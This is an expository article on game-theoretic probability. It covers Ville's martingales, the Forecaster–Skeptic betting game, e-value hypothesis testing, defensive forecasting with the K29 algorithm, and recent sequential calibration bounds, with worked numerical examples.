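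The sequence HTHTHT… satisfies the first axiom with a limit of 1/2 but fails the second, because the rule "take every odd toss" selects only heads. Someone who bet on heads at only those tosses would always win, and von Mises wanted to exclude gambling systems of this kind.

If every mathematical function counts as a selection rule, no collectives exist, because for any sequence of heads and tails some function selects exactly the heads. After hearing the philosopher Karl Popper speak on collectives in Vienna in February 1935, Wald solved this problem by allowing only a countable family of rules, such as those expressible in a given logical system. He proved in 1936–37 that collectives then exist.

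Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009), in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, explain Wald's construction for a finite number of rules. Two tosses belong to the same class if exactly the same rules select them, and the outcomes within each class alternate, starting with heads. Each rule selects whole classes, so half of the tosses it selects are heads. With the single rule "take every toss that follows a head", this produces HHTTHHTT… For an infinite family, Wald added the rules one by one at long intervals.

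Because every class starts with heads, heads never fall behind tails in such a sequence. With a real coin, the lead would change repeatedly. Jean Ville, a French student who had attended the same seminar, pointed out in 1936 that no countable family of rules can exclude this kind of defect, and he gave the proofs in his 1939 thesis.

A bettor can exploit the defect even when selection rules cannot detect it. Suppose the family includes, for every k, the rule "take the next toss whenever heads lead by exactly k". If heads never trail and some lead recurs infinitely often, let k be the smallest such lead. After some point, every toss made at that lead must be heads, so the rule for k selects almost only heads, which a collective does not allow. So no lead recurs infinitely often, and the lead must grow without limit, though slowly enough for the share of heads to approach 1/2. A bettor who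 starts with 1 and stakes 1 on heads at even odds in every round has capital equal to 1 plus the lead, so this capital also grows without limit.

Ville therefore replaced selection rules with betting strategies that never risk putting the bettor in debt. He called the bettor's capital over time a martingale, and proved that for every event of probability zero there is a nonnegative martingale that grows without limit if the event happens.

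Wald was unmoved, and at a colloquium in Geneva in 1937 he protested that critics who had faulted collectives for excluding some sequences now faulted them for not excluding enough. Bienvenu and colleagues believe that Wald never mentioned Ville's work afterwards. According to *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), Ville cites Wald often but does not mention that his own proof closely resembles Wald's construction.

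Game-theoretic probability thus grew out of an objection to Wald's early work on randomness. It owes little to his decision theory, since Ville's bettor has no loss function or minimax rule. Wald's work became connected to betting again in 1943, when he designed a statistical test that was in effect a betting strategy, though he didn't call it one.

### Forecaster, Skeptic and nature

Blaise Pascal used prices as probabilities in 1654. Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla retell his example in *How to base probability theory on perfect-information games* (2009). Peter and Paul are playing for 64 pistoles, and Peter needs one more win while Paul needs two. If Paul wins the next round, the players are tied and his position is worth 32 pistoles. He now has an even chance of 32 or nothing, which is worth 16. Paul could also turn 16 pistoles into 64 by betting everything on himself in each of the next two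 rounds and winning both. The probability that he wins both rounds is therefore 16/64 = 1/4.

Shafer and Vovk's basic game extends this to any number of rounds. The learner is now called Forecaster and sets the prices. Skeptic starts with a fixed sum, and each round has four steps:

1. Forecaster announces a price μ between 0 and 1.
2. Skeptic buys M tickets, each of which costs μ and will pay y. M may be a fraction, or negative, which means selling tickets.
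3. Nature (Shafer and Vovk say "Reality") announces the outcome y, also between 0 and 1.
4. Skeptic's capital changes by M(y − μ).

For example, let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If Forecaster announces 0.3 and Skeptic buys two tickets, Skeptic gains 1.4 if it rains and loses 0.6 if it stays dry. Nothing in these rules is random. Everyone sees every move, and nature may choose the outcome to ruin Skeptic.

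The upper probability of an event is the smallest starting capital (strictly, the infimum) with which Skeptic can, without ever risking debt, guarantee reaching 1 if the event happens. The lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability that the event does not happen. If the upper and lower probabilities are equal, their shared value is the event's probability.

A fair coin is the special case in which Forecaster must always announce 1/2 and nature must choose 0 or 1. Given any set of m sequences of N tosses, Skeptic can divide a capital of 1 into m equal parts, one for each sequence, and always bet all of each part on the next outcome in its sequence. If one of these sequences occurs, its part doubles N times, and Skeptic ends with 2^N/m. The upper probability of the set is therefore at most m/2^N. The same argument applied to the remaining sequences shows that the lower probability is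 at least m/2^N, so the set has exactly the probability given by counting cases.

### A betting proof of the strong law of large numbers

By the strong law of large numbers, the share of heads in tosses of a fair coin converges to 1/2 with probability 1. In the game, this means Skeptic has a strategy that never risks debt and makes Skeptic infinitely rich if the share does not converge to 1/2. We prove the half that concerns too many heads.

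Skeptic can stake a fixed fraction ε of the current capital on heads in every round by buying 2ε tickets for each unit of capital. This multiplies the capital by 1 + ε after heads and by 1 − ε after tails. The table shows the result of 1,000 tosses for a starting capital of 1.

| Strategy | 500 heads | 550 heads | 600 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake 2% on heads | 0.82 | 6.1 | 45 |
| Stake 10% on heads | 0.007 | 150 | 3.4 million |
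| Stake 20% on heads | 0.000000001 | 0.87 | 556 million |
| Follow Laplace's rule | 0.04 | 5.9 | 22 million |

With a stake of 10 per cent and 600 heads, for instance, the capital is 1.1⁶⁰⁰ × 0.9⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 3.4 million. The proof applies the same calculation to an endless sequence:

1. After n tosses with h heads, the capital is (1 + ε)^h × (1 − ε)^(n−h).
2. For x between −1/2 and 1/2, ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x². The logarithm of the capital is therefore at least ε(2h − n) − ε²n.
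3. If the share of heads is at least 1/2 + ε, then 2h − n ≥ 2εn, and the logarithm is at least ε²n.
4. If this happens at infinitely many tosses, the capital exceeds every bound.
5. Skeptic doesn't know in advance how large the excess of heads will be, and so puts half of the starting capital in an account with ε = 1/2, a quarter in one with ε = 1/4, an eighth in one with ε = 1/8, and so on. If the share of heads keeps returning to some level above 1/2, at least one account grows without limit.

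Skeptic can also make the capital tend to infinity by setting half of it aside each time it doubles. The starting capital can be as small as we like, so the upper probability of too many heads is zero. Betting on tails shows the same for too many tails. A similar argument shows that the average difference between outcomes and prices tends to zero when prices change and outcomes can be any numbers between 0 and 1.

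*On a simple strategy weakly forcing the strong law of large numbers* replaces the infinitely many accounts with one, whose stakes depend on the past average of nature's moves. For a fair coin, Laplace's rule of succession gives a strategy of this kind. After k heads in n tosses, Skeptic bets as if the probability of heads were (k + 1)/(n + 2), staking a fraction of capital equal to twice the difference between this number and 1/2. The last row of the table shows that this succeeds without choosing ε. The strategy is the same mixture of constant forecasts that kept regret small under log loss, with money as the weight. If Skeptic divides the capital equally among N strategies, the logarithm of the final capital is at most ln N lower than if all of it had gone to the best strategy, which is the regret bound for N experts.

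*Logic of subjective probability* (2023) gives a version for a fixed number of rounds, N. Skeptic has a strategy which guarantees that either the capital is multiplied by at least 1/δ or the average outcome is less than 1/√(δN) above the average forecast. With 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, either Skeptic ends with at least 100 times the starting capital or the average outcome is less than 0.1 above the average forecast.

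### Why should a rich Skeptic discredit Forecaster?

Suppose Forecaster's prices are the true expected values. By Ville's inequality, a Skeptic who starts with 1 and never risks debt has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching capital c. For the proof, suppose Skeptic stops betting once the capital reaches c. Fair bets keep the expected capital at 1, and the capital is never negative, so c times the probability of reaching c is at most 1. The inequality also holds for a supermartingale, which is a capital process that cannot be expected to grow at the prices offered. An example is the capital of a Skeptic who makes these bets but sometimes discards money.

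The version for upper probability doesn't require true expected values. Skeptic starts with 1/c, divides every bet in the original strategy by c, and stops on reaching 1. The event that the original strategy's capital ever reaches c therefore has upper probability at most 1/c.

The ban on debt is essential. A gambler with unlimited credit can start with a stake of 1, double it after every loss, and almost surely come out 1 ahead. Without credit, the gambler needs a capital of 1,023 to cover ten losses in a row, and a win of 1 increases that capital by only about 0.1%.

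Neither theorem prevents nature from choosing heads 1,000 times in a row. To connect the game with the world, we need a further principle, named after the nineteenth-century philosopher Augustin Cournot. Cournot's principle is that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. In betting terms, Skeptic will not multiply the capital at risk by a large factor if the forecasts are good. If Skeptic does, we may reject the forecasts as false, according to *Predictions as statements and decisions*. Shafer and colleagues apply this to a stock whose opening price is the forecast and whose closing price is the outcome. Skeptic is then a day trader, and Cournot's principle becomes a form of the efficient market hypothesis.

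Skeptic's failure to get rich is much weaker evidence about Forecaster than Skeptic's success. On the sequence HTHTHT…, at even odds, staking 10 per cent of the capital on heads every time loses 1 per cent every two tosses, while betting that each toss will differ from the last makes Skeptic rich. So when a strategy fails to make money, this is evidence only that the forecasts lack the defects that strategy could have exploited. In theory, one universal strategy can exploit all such defects, but no computer can carry it out.

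### When Forecaster offers few bets

A single price can leave the probability of an event largely undetermined. Let y be the fraction of tomorrow during which it will rain, and suppose that Forecaster announces a price of 1/2 for y. With a capital of 1/2, Skeptic can buy one ticket, which pays 1 if it rains all day. No smaller capital is enough, so the upper probability that it rains all day is 1/2. To be sure of having 1 if it does not rain all day, however, Skeptic must start with 1, because buying tickets would lose money if the day stayed dry, and selling them would lose money if it rained for all but a minute. The lower probability that it rains all day is therefore 1 − 1 = 0.

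The same two numbers come from a credal set, the set of all distributions of y with mean 1/2. Across this set, the probability of rain all day ranges from 0, if it always rains for half the day, to 1/2, if each day is completely wet or completely dry with equal chances.

Shafer and colleagues state the general rule for finitely many outcomes. The bets Forecaster offers in a round determine a credal set, which contains every distribution under which no bet gives Skeptic a positive expected gain. The upper price of a payoff, meaning the least capital that guarantees Skeptic at least that payoff, equals the largest expected payoff over the credal set. The fewer bets Forecaster offers, the larger this set is. In each round, nature may use a different distribution from the set, depending on earlier outcomes.

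*Imprecise probability trees* (De Cooman and Hermans, 2008) gives the example of a nearly fair coin. Suppose Forecaster is sure only that the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 on each toss, and so sells tickets on heads at 0.6 and buys them at 0.4. Three heads in a row then have a lower probability of 0.4³ = 0.064 and an upper probability of 0.6³ = 0.216, whereas for a fair coin both are 0.125. In the long run, Skeptic can get rich if the share of heads stays outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6, but not if it keeps varying within that range. A result of 600 heads in 1,000 tosses would not discredit this Forecaster either.

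De Cooman and Hermans use such examples to connect the betting game with Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability. For Walley, a person's beliefs consist of the gambles they are willing to accept, and the lower price of a gamble is the most they would pay for it. By De Cooman and Hermans's Matching Theorem, every game with a bounded number of rounds and no sure gain for Skeptic corresponds to a Walley model with the same lower prices, and vice versa. The bets open to Skeptic are the opposite sides of the gambles that Forecaster has agreed to accept.

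They offer the theorem to fill a gap they see in the game, where beliefs seem to get "little or no attention" and no rule is given for how Forecaster should choose the prices. Shafer and Vovk can reply that Cournot's principle gives the prices a meaning without reference to anyone's beliefs. Walley reads a lower price of 0.4 as Forecaster's commitment to buy at that price, whereas under Cournot's principle it is a prediction, which others can test, that nobody will get rich by selling at that price.

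### What does the game add?

The two theories agree if Forecaster's prices come from a single probability distribution for the whole sequence. For outcomes of 0 and 1, Shafer and Vovk proved that the upper price of any bounded measurable quantity then equals its expected value. This agreement can make betting seem like a mere redescription of measure theory. William Feller's two-sentence review of Ville's first note made it clear that he could not see why anyone would want to prove such results. According to Bienvenu and colleagues, most probabilists by the 1950s regarded an unbounded martingale as just another event of probability zero. Ville's idea survived mainly because Joseph Doob made martingales a tool within measure theory.

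The game is more useful when a theory gives probabilities for some events but not others. Suppose a doctor chooses a treatment for each patient, and Forecaster then announces the probability of recovery. A probability measure for the whole sequence must also cover the doctor's choices, even if nobody knows how to assign probabilities to them. One can use the set of all measures that agree with the forecasts, but Shafer and colleagues find it awkward to suppose that the choices follow a completely unknown probability law. In the game, the doctor announces the treatment before Forecaster sets the price, and Skeptic bets only on recovery. Skeptic's guarantees hold however the doctor chooses and whatever private information the doctor or nature has.

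The game can also continue after an event of probability zero, since Forecaster just announces the next price. In measure theory, conditional probabilities after such an event are arbitrary. However, Shafer and colleagues concede that some topics, such as ergodic theory, are inherently measure-theoretic and offer little room for the game. For a coin with fully specified probabilities, the main advantage of a betting proof is that it supplies a strategy anyone can run on real data.

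### Testing by betting

Such strategies are used most in statistics. The p-value, the usual measure of evidence against a hypothesis, is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true. It depends on when the experimenter planned to stop collecting data. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, give the example of a coin that lands HHTHHHHH. If the plan was to toss it eight times, the p-value for a fair coin is the probability of at least seven heads, 9/256 or 0.035. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, the p-value is the probability of getting such a run within eight tosses, 20/256 or 0.078. Only the first is below the conventional limit of 0.05.

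Experimenters often don't decide in advance how much data to collect. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56 per cent admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data. An experimenter who keeps collecting data until the p-value is small enough can reject a true hypothesis far too often.

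Skeptic's capital does not depend on the plan. Staking half of the capital on heads in each round turns 1 into 1.5⁷ × 0.5 ≈ 8.5. This is an e-value, a nonnegative number calculated from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality, someone who rejects the hypothesis when the capital first reaches 20 will reject a true one at most 5 per cent of the time, no matter how often they look or why they stop. This protection makes the hypothesis harder to reject. Here the capital is well short of 20, and even the best fixed stake in hindsight, 75 per cent, would have reached only 12.6.

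One can design an e-value to match any ordinary test. For example, a bet that pays 20 if at least seven of eight tosses are heads, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 0.70 for a fair coin. It would have rejected the hypothesis here. But if the bet fails, Skeptic has no capital left to continue betting. Ramdas and Wang therefore prefer bets that maximize the expected logarithm of the capital if the alternative hypothesis is true. These bets never risk everything, and further experiments can multiply the result.

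Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which he designed in April 1943, already works like this. After each observation, the statistician multiplies a running total by the observation's probability under the alternative and divides by its probability under the hypothesis being tested. If the hypothesis is a fair coin and the alternative is a coin with a 75 per cent chance of heads, the total is multiplied by 1.5 after heads and by 0.5 after tails, like the capital of a Skeptic who stakes half on heads each time. The statistician stops and decides when the total becomes large or small enough. According to *Testing randomness* (2019), no test with error rates at least as low reaches a decision sooner on average, under either hypothesis. Wald proved the bound on the error rate from scratch, although he knew of Ville's thesis, according to *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must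 rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020).

Wald fixed the stopping rule in advance. Robbins and his colleagues later developed methods that remain valid at every moment, and e-values continue that work. Ramdas and Wang present e-values as a theory of evidence, in contrast to Wald and Savage's theory of decisions. According to *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), Wald also proposed estimating an unknown alternative from the earlier observations before each new one, a method still in use.

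A hypothesis that consists of many distributions, such as that all the tosses come from a single coin of unknown bias, is harder to test. A bet that gains on heads would favour Skeptic if the coin always landed heads, and a bet that gains on tails would favour him if it always landed tails, so no bet on the next toss is fair to Forecaster under every bias. Yet twenty tosses that alternate between heads and tails discredit the hypothesis. Ramdas and colleagues have Skeptic play a separate game against each possible bias and count only the smallest of the resulting capitals. Suppose Skeptic gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, and afterwards gives a change from the previous toss a probability of 0.9. After twenty alternating tosses, his smallest capital is the one against a fair coin, 1.8¹⁹ ≈ 71,000.

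The smallest capital is an e-process, meaning that its value at any stopping time is an e-value, but it need not be a supermartingale. *Betting on Bets* (2026) uses such processes to test whether, for every level, one random quantity is at least as likely as another to exceed it.

Much current work tries to reduce the drawbacks of this protection. In the half-stake example, seven heads in a row bring Skeptic's capital to 17.1, and an eighth would bring it to 25.6, although 20 is enough. Staking only 2.9 on the eighth toss would reach 20 on heads and leave more money on tails. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) uses this idea to improve such tests in general.

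*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) instead lowers the threshold for experimenters who commit to a maximum number of rounds. With at most eight tosses of a fair coin, the half-stake strategy has only a 10/256 chance, or 3.9 per cent, of reaching 8.5 or more. The experimenter can then reject as soon as the strategy reaches 8.5, which it just does with HHTHHHHH. But continuing to an eleventh toss would raise the error rate to 5.2 per cent.

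Other researchers use e-values to check forecasts and models while they are in use. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) does this for machine-learning models that have been corrected for changes in how common each category is. The corrected model bets against the original, and the user accepts the correction once the corrected model's capital is large enough.

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) tests calibration, the agreement between forecasts and observed frequencies. If a forecaster repeatedly gives a 70 per cent chance that inflation will stay below some level, inflation should stay below it about 70 per cent of the time. When year-ahead forecasts are made every quarter, Skeptic must place three more bets before the first one pays out. Skeptic therefore cannot reinvest the winnings in those bets, and Ville's inequality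 does not apply to the product of the quarterly results. One remedy is to divide the forecasts among four accounts, so that each bet in an account is settled before the next is placed, and to apply the inequality to each account separately.

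## How does a betting test become a forecasting method?

In a betting test, Forecaster announces a price and Skeptic then looks for a profitable bet. Suppose Skeptic must instead reveal beforehand how many tickets he would buy at each possible price. Forecaster can then look for a price at which Skeptic cannot profit. Such a price always exists if Skeptic's demand varies continuously with the price, so a continuous strategy for testing forecasts also gives a way to make forecasts that pass the test. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer published this method in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005). The method requires no assumptions about nature, which may see the forecast before choosing the outcome.

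### A price at which Skeptic cannot gain

Let S(p) be the number of tickets Skeptic would buy at price p, with a negative number meaning that he sells. If the outcome y is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, he gains S(p)(y − p). Forecaster's choice depends on the sign of S:

- If S(p) = 0 at some price, Forecaster announces that price and Skeptic makes no bet.
- If S is positive everywhere, Forecaster announces 1. Skeptic pays 1 for each ticket and gets back at most 1.
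- If S is negative everywhere, Forecaster announces 0. Skeptic gives tickets away and may have to pay out on them.

A continuous function that is positive at one price and negative at another is zero somewhere between them, by the intermediate value theorem, so there are no other cases. Skeptic's capital therefore never rises, whatever nature does. Forecaster can find the zero by repeatedly halving the interval in which S changes sign, and ten halvings locate it to within 0.001.

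The argument needs a minimax or fixed-point theorem when there are more than two possible outcomes. *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces this general version to a lemma that Leonid Levin proved in the theory of random sequences. A similar step sets prices in markets whose bettors hold credal sets.

The forecasts are only as good as the test. A Skeptic who always stakes a fixed fraction of his capital on rain has a positive S at every price, so Forecaster announces 1 every day. This does ensure that it never rains more often than forecast. If Skeptic also bets against rain from a second account, Forecaster announces 1 when there has been more rain than forecast so far, and 0 when there has been less. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that one version of this rule repeats the previous day's weather. Over T days, its average forecast differs from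 the frequency of rain by at most 1/T. The forecasts become more sensible only if Skeptic looks for errors around each forecast value separately.

### Three rounds of K29

The K29 algorithm does this using a kernel k(p, p′), a function that measures how similar two forecasts are. Skeptic's demand at price p is

S(p) = Σ k(p, p_i)(y_i − p_i), added up over all earlier rounds i.

This is positive if it has rained more often than forecast on days with forecasts similar to p, and negative if it has rained less often. Let k(p, p′) = exp(−25(p − p′)²), which is 1 for identical forecasts, 0.78 for forecasts 0.1 apart and 0.002 for forecasts 0.5 apart. Suppose it rains on the first and third days but not on the second.

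1. There are no past errors, so S is zero everywhere and any forecast will do. Forecaster announces 0.5. It rains, so the error y − p is 0.5.
2. Now S(p) = 0.5 × k(p, 0.5), which is positive everywhere. Forecaster announces 1. The day is dry, and the error is −1.
3. Forecasts near 0.5 have been too low and forecasts near 1 too high, so S(p) = 0.5 × k(p, 0.5) − k(p, 1). Setting this to zero and taking logarithms gives 25 × (0.75 − p) = ln 2, or p = 0.722. Forecaster announces 0.722. It rains, and the error is 0.278.

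A forecast of 1 after a single wet day seems too extreme. Vovk's *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* therefore studies a variant, K29*, which adds ½k(p, p)(1 − 2p) to S(p) to move the forecast towards 1/2. In the second round above, K29* gives 0.69 instead of 1.

Vovk and his co-authors ran K29 with a much narrower kernel on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule. K29's forecasts dropped fairly quickly when the zeros began, while Laplace's rule, which averages over the whole past, would still give about 0.25 after all 1,000 zeros. When the ones began, K29's forecasts rose again but lingered around 0.5.

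### Why the forecasts are calibrated

To see why K29 works, weight each pair of errors by the similarity of the two forecasts and add them all up:

Q = Σ Σ k(p_i, p_j)(y_i − p_i)(y_j − p_j).

If the errors at similar forecasts all had the same sign, Q would grow in proportion to T². But a new round with forecast p and outcome y adds only

2(y − p)S(p) + k(p, p)(y − p)².

The first term is twice Skeptic's gain, which Forecaster keeps at or below zero. The second is at most 1 if k(p, p) = 1, so Q is at most T. Blackwell's approachability proof relies on the same cancellation. The name K29 refers to Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers, where such cross terms average to zero because the outcomes are random. Here, Forecaster chooses forecasts so the cross terms cannot be positive. With K29*, a round in which Forecaster finds a zero adds exactly k(p, p)p(1 − p) to Q, whichever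 outcome occurs. This is at most a quarter of k(p, p), which halves the error bounds below.

To check calibration near 0.7, let f be a tent-shaped weight that is 1 at 0.7 and falls in straight lines to 0 at 0.6 and 0.8. The forecasts are calibrated there if Σ f(p_t)(y_t − p_t) is small compared with the total weight Σ f(p_t). For a particular kernel, Vovk proves that K29* guarantees

|Σ f(p_t)(y_t − p_t)| ≤ ‖f‖ × √(T/3), where ‖f‖² = (∫ f)² + ∫ (f′)²,

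for every sequence of outcomes and every f with bounded slope. The tent has an area of 0.1 and a slope of 10 on each side, so ‖f‖ is about 4.5, and over 10,000 days the sum is at most 258. If forecasts near 0.7 have a total weight of 5,000, the frequency of rain on those days is within about 5 percentage points of the forecasts. Over a million days, with half of the total weight near 0.7 again, it is within about half a point. A narrower tent has steeper sides and so a weaker guarantee.

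### How can this be, if calibration is impossible?

In 1985 David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence. In Dawid's construction, nature makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keeps the day dry otherwise.

The standard calibration error measures the failure. Each number p that Forecaster has announced contributes the absolute difference between the number of rainy days with that forecast and p times the number of all days with that forecast. The calibration error is the sum of these differences. Against Dawid's nature, all days with the same forecast have the same weather, so their errors cannot cancel. Each day's error is at least 1/2, so the total over T days is at least T/2 for any deterministic forecaster. A forecaster who always announces 1/2 attains this minimum.

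K29* is deterministic, so its standard error is this large too. But its forecasts stay close to 0.5 on average. To show this, we set f(p) = 1/2 − p in Vovk's inequality. This function has ‖f‖ = 1, so over 10,000 days the sum of f(p)(y − p) is at most 58. Against Dawid's nature, each term is at least half the distance between the forecast and 0.5, so the average distance is at most 0.012. Setting f = 1 in the same inequality then shows that it rains on between 48 and 52 per cent of the days.

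Anyone who rounded these forecasts to the nearest ten per cent would see a long run of 50s and rain about half of the time. Only someone who sorted 0.499 and 0.501 into different groups would notice that every forecast was on the wrong side of 0.5. Continuous tests can't make such a sharp distinction, so, as Vovk and colleagues explain, their theorem doesn't contradict Dawid's.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra had found another solution in 1998. They let Forecaster randomize, so that nature must choose the weather before learning the forecast.

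Randomly rounding K29's forecasts gives their result. Perdomo and Recht adapt this procedure from Sham Kakade and Foster. Suppose the permitted forecasts are 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. If K29 gives 0.89, Forecaster announces 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2, so the average is 0.89. As the unrounded forecast moves from 0.85 to 0.95, the probability of announcing 0.90 rises steadily from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The probability of announcing a given number is therefore a tent function of the unrounded forecast, which a continuous test can handle.

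With m permitted forecasts, we can use a kernel that multiplies each tent's heights at p and p′ and adds up the products. Then Q is the sum of the squared errors under the m tents. Since Q is at most T, the absolute errors add up to at most √(mT). Random rounding adds error of the same order, and the gap between the unrounded and announced forecasts adds about T/m. These amounts balance when m is about T^(1/3), giving a total of order T^(2/3). For a million days, that is about a hundred permitted forecasts and a calibration error of order 10,000, or 1 per cent of the days. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) describes the same balance in Foster's 1999 proof, which uses Blackwell's theorem.

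### The best known rates

Nobody improved on the exponent 2/3 for more than two decades. In 2025 Yuval Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount. *Efficient Sequential Calibration* gives a forecaster that achieves an exponent below 2/3 and runs in reasonable time. In October, Dai and Fishelson (2026) proved the first explicit exponent below 2/3 in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. Their proof uses the minimax theorem, so it doesn't provide a practical algorithm.

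| Calibration error over T rounds | Forecaster can guarantee | Nature can force |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, deterministic forecaster | T/2 | T/2 |
| Standard, randomized forecaster | order T^0.66294 | order T^0.54389 |
| Smooth | order √T | order √T |

Ignoring constants, the new exponent lowers the error over a million rounds from 10,000 to about 9,500, while the lower bound is about 1,800.

The improvement comes from choosing forecasts so that new errors cancel more of the old ones. Suppose at first that Forecaster knows the true chance of rain each day and rounds it up or down to a permitted forecast. Rounding up makes the forecast too high. If the chance of rain on a later day is above that same permitted forecast, Forecaster can round down to it and cancel some of the earlier error.

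Dagan and colleagues turned this into a board game. One player points to an empty cell in a row. The other may erase any minus signs to its left and any plus signs to its right, and then writes a plus or minus sign in the cell. The signs left at the end stand for errors that Forecaster never cancelled. Dai and Fishelson found a better strategy for the player who writes the signs and a tighter way of translating the game into forecasts. The minimax theorem then removes the assumption that Forecaster knows the chance of rain.

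The lowest smooth calibration error that a forecaster can guarantee is now known to grow as √T. This error is the largest value of Σ f(p_t)(y_t − p_t) over all functions f that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1. Such functions have ‖f‖ of at most √2, so by Vovk's inequality K29* keeps the error below 0.82√T, or 82 over 10,000 days. Until November 2026, the best lower bound was of order T^(1/3). *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) raised it to 9√T/155, with a proof based partly on ideas from the AI model GPT-6 Astra.

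When outcomes are fair coin tosses, a forecaster can keep the smooth error to a power of log T by shading each forecast slightly away from 1/2 to offset past errors, even though the number of heads strays from T/2 by order √T. Ji and Gu give nature a strategy that makes shading cause errors of its own. When outcomes have exceeded forecasts so far, nature raises the probability of a 1 above 1/2. To offset the past errors, Forecaster must then announce an even higher number, which is too high on average. When forecasts have exceeded outcomes, nature lowers the probability below 1/2, and Forecaster must announce a number that is too low on average. The test function f(p) = 1/2 − p detects this pattern. If Forecaster doesn't shade enough, the accumulated error reaches √T/3, and nature then repeats the same outcome until the end so that the error can't shrink.

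Another measure is the calibration distance, the smallest total change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. According to Ji and Gu, a deterministic method from 2025 keeps this distance to at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence of T days. Over 10,000 days, the average change per forecast is at most about 0.02.

### Experts as bettors

Defensive forecasting can also keep regret low, if each bet compares the learner with one expert. Give each of N experts an account with a starting capital of 1. After each round, multiply expert j's capital by

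exp(η × (learner's loss − loss of expert j)).

An expert's capital grows when the expert does better than the learner. For log loss with η = 1, the multiplier is the expert's probability for the outcome divided by the learner's. If the learner's forecast p is the true probability of rain, the expected multiplier is 1, so this is a fair bet at the learner's odds. For squared error, it is at most 1 whenever η is at most 2. The expert's capital is then a supermartingale, and so is the average capital of all the experts.

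The learner looks for a forecast at which the average capital cannot grow. If some p makes the growth factor the same after rain and after a dry day, that factor equals its expected value under p, which is at most 1. If there is no such p, the factor for one outcome is larger at every p. The learner then forecasts that outcome with certainty, so the larger factor is the expected value and is also at most 1. Either way, the average capital never exceeds 1, so no expert's capital exceeds N. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total loss exceeds any expert's by at most (ln N)/η, which is the Aggregating Algorithm's bound.

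Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues (2010) prove in *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice* that the two methods give the same guarantee whenever both apply, and often the same predictions. For example, if two experts with equal capital give rain probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the learner must forecast the Bayesian average, 0.65, to keep the experts' average capital from growing under log loss. With a forecast of 0.6, that capital would grow by 8 per cent if it rained, and with 0.7 it would grow by 17 per cent if it didn't.

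The betting version extends easily to experts who react to the learner. For example, an expert may advise "five points higher than whatever you announce, up to 100 per cent". Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, calls such experts second-guessing. If their advice depends continuously on the learner's forecast, the learner can find a forecast in the same way as before. Chernov and colleagues show that the Aggregating Algorithm can also handle these experts, but only with a fixed-point theorem.

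### Regret bounds and laws of probability

The connection goes beyond experts. *On Equivalence of Martingale Tail Bounds and Deterministic Regret Inequalities* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2015) shows that a regret bound for all sequences implies a statement about random sequences, which in turn implies a regret bound.

In their simplest example, nature chooses a vector z_t of length at most 1 in each round, in any number of dimensions. The learner chooses a vector x_t of length at most 1 and loses the inner product x_t·z_t. Gradient descent starts at zero, moves by −z_t/√T after each round and returns to the nearest permitted vector if it has gone too far. Its regret against every fixed vector is at most √T. The best fixed vector points directly against the sum of the z_t and has a total loss of −‖Σ z_t‖. Therefore, on every sequence,

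‖Σ z_t‖ ≤ √T + Σ x_t·(−z_t).

If the z_t are random, each with mean zero given the past, then the last sum is the winnings of a gambler who stakes x_t in a fair game. By a standard inequality, these winnings exceed u with probability at most exp(−u²/(2T)), so the sum of the random vectors is longer than √T + u with at most the same probability. For 10,000 steps and u = 300, a random walk in any number of dimensions ends more than 400 from its starting point with probability at most 1.1 per cent.

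In the other direction, suppose we know only that the expected length of such a random sum is at most c√T. By the minimax theorem, some strategy has regret of at most c√T on every sequence, random or not. Rakhlin and Sridharan alternate between the two directions several times to sharpen both kinds of bounds.

### Calibrated without knowing anything

Calibration therefore seems to be weak evidence of skill. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) argues that a randomized forecaster can be calibrated without any knowledge of how the data arise, so calibration alone cannot distinguish an expert from someone who knows nothing.

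Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate this with weather that alternates between rainy and dry days. A forecaster who announces a 100 per cent chance of rain before each rainy day and 0 per cent before each dry day is always right and perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who announces 50 per cent every day is also perfectly calibrated.

They recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score, which is the average squared error. It is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The refinement score is the variance of the outcomes among days with the same forecast, averaged over all days. It is 0 for the first forecaster, who separates wet days from dry ones, and 0.25 for the second. No forecasting method can guarantee a low refinement score on every sequence, because fair coin tosses can't be predicted better than chance.

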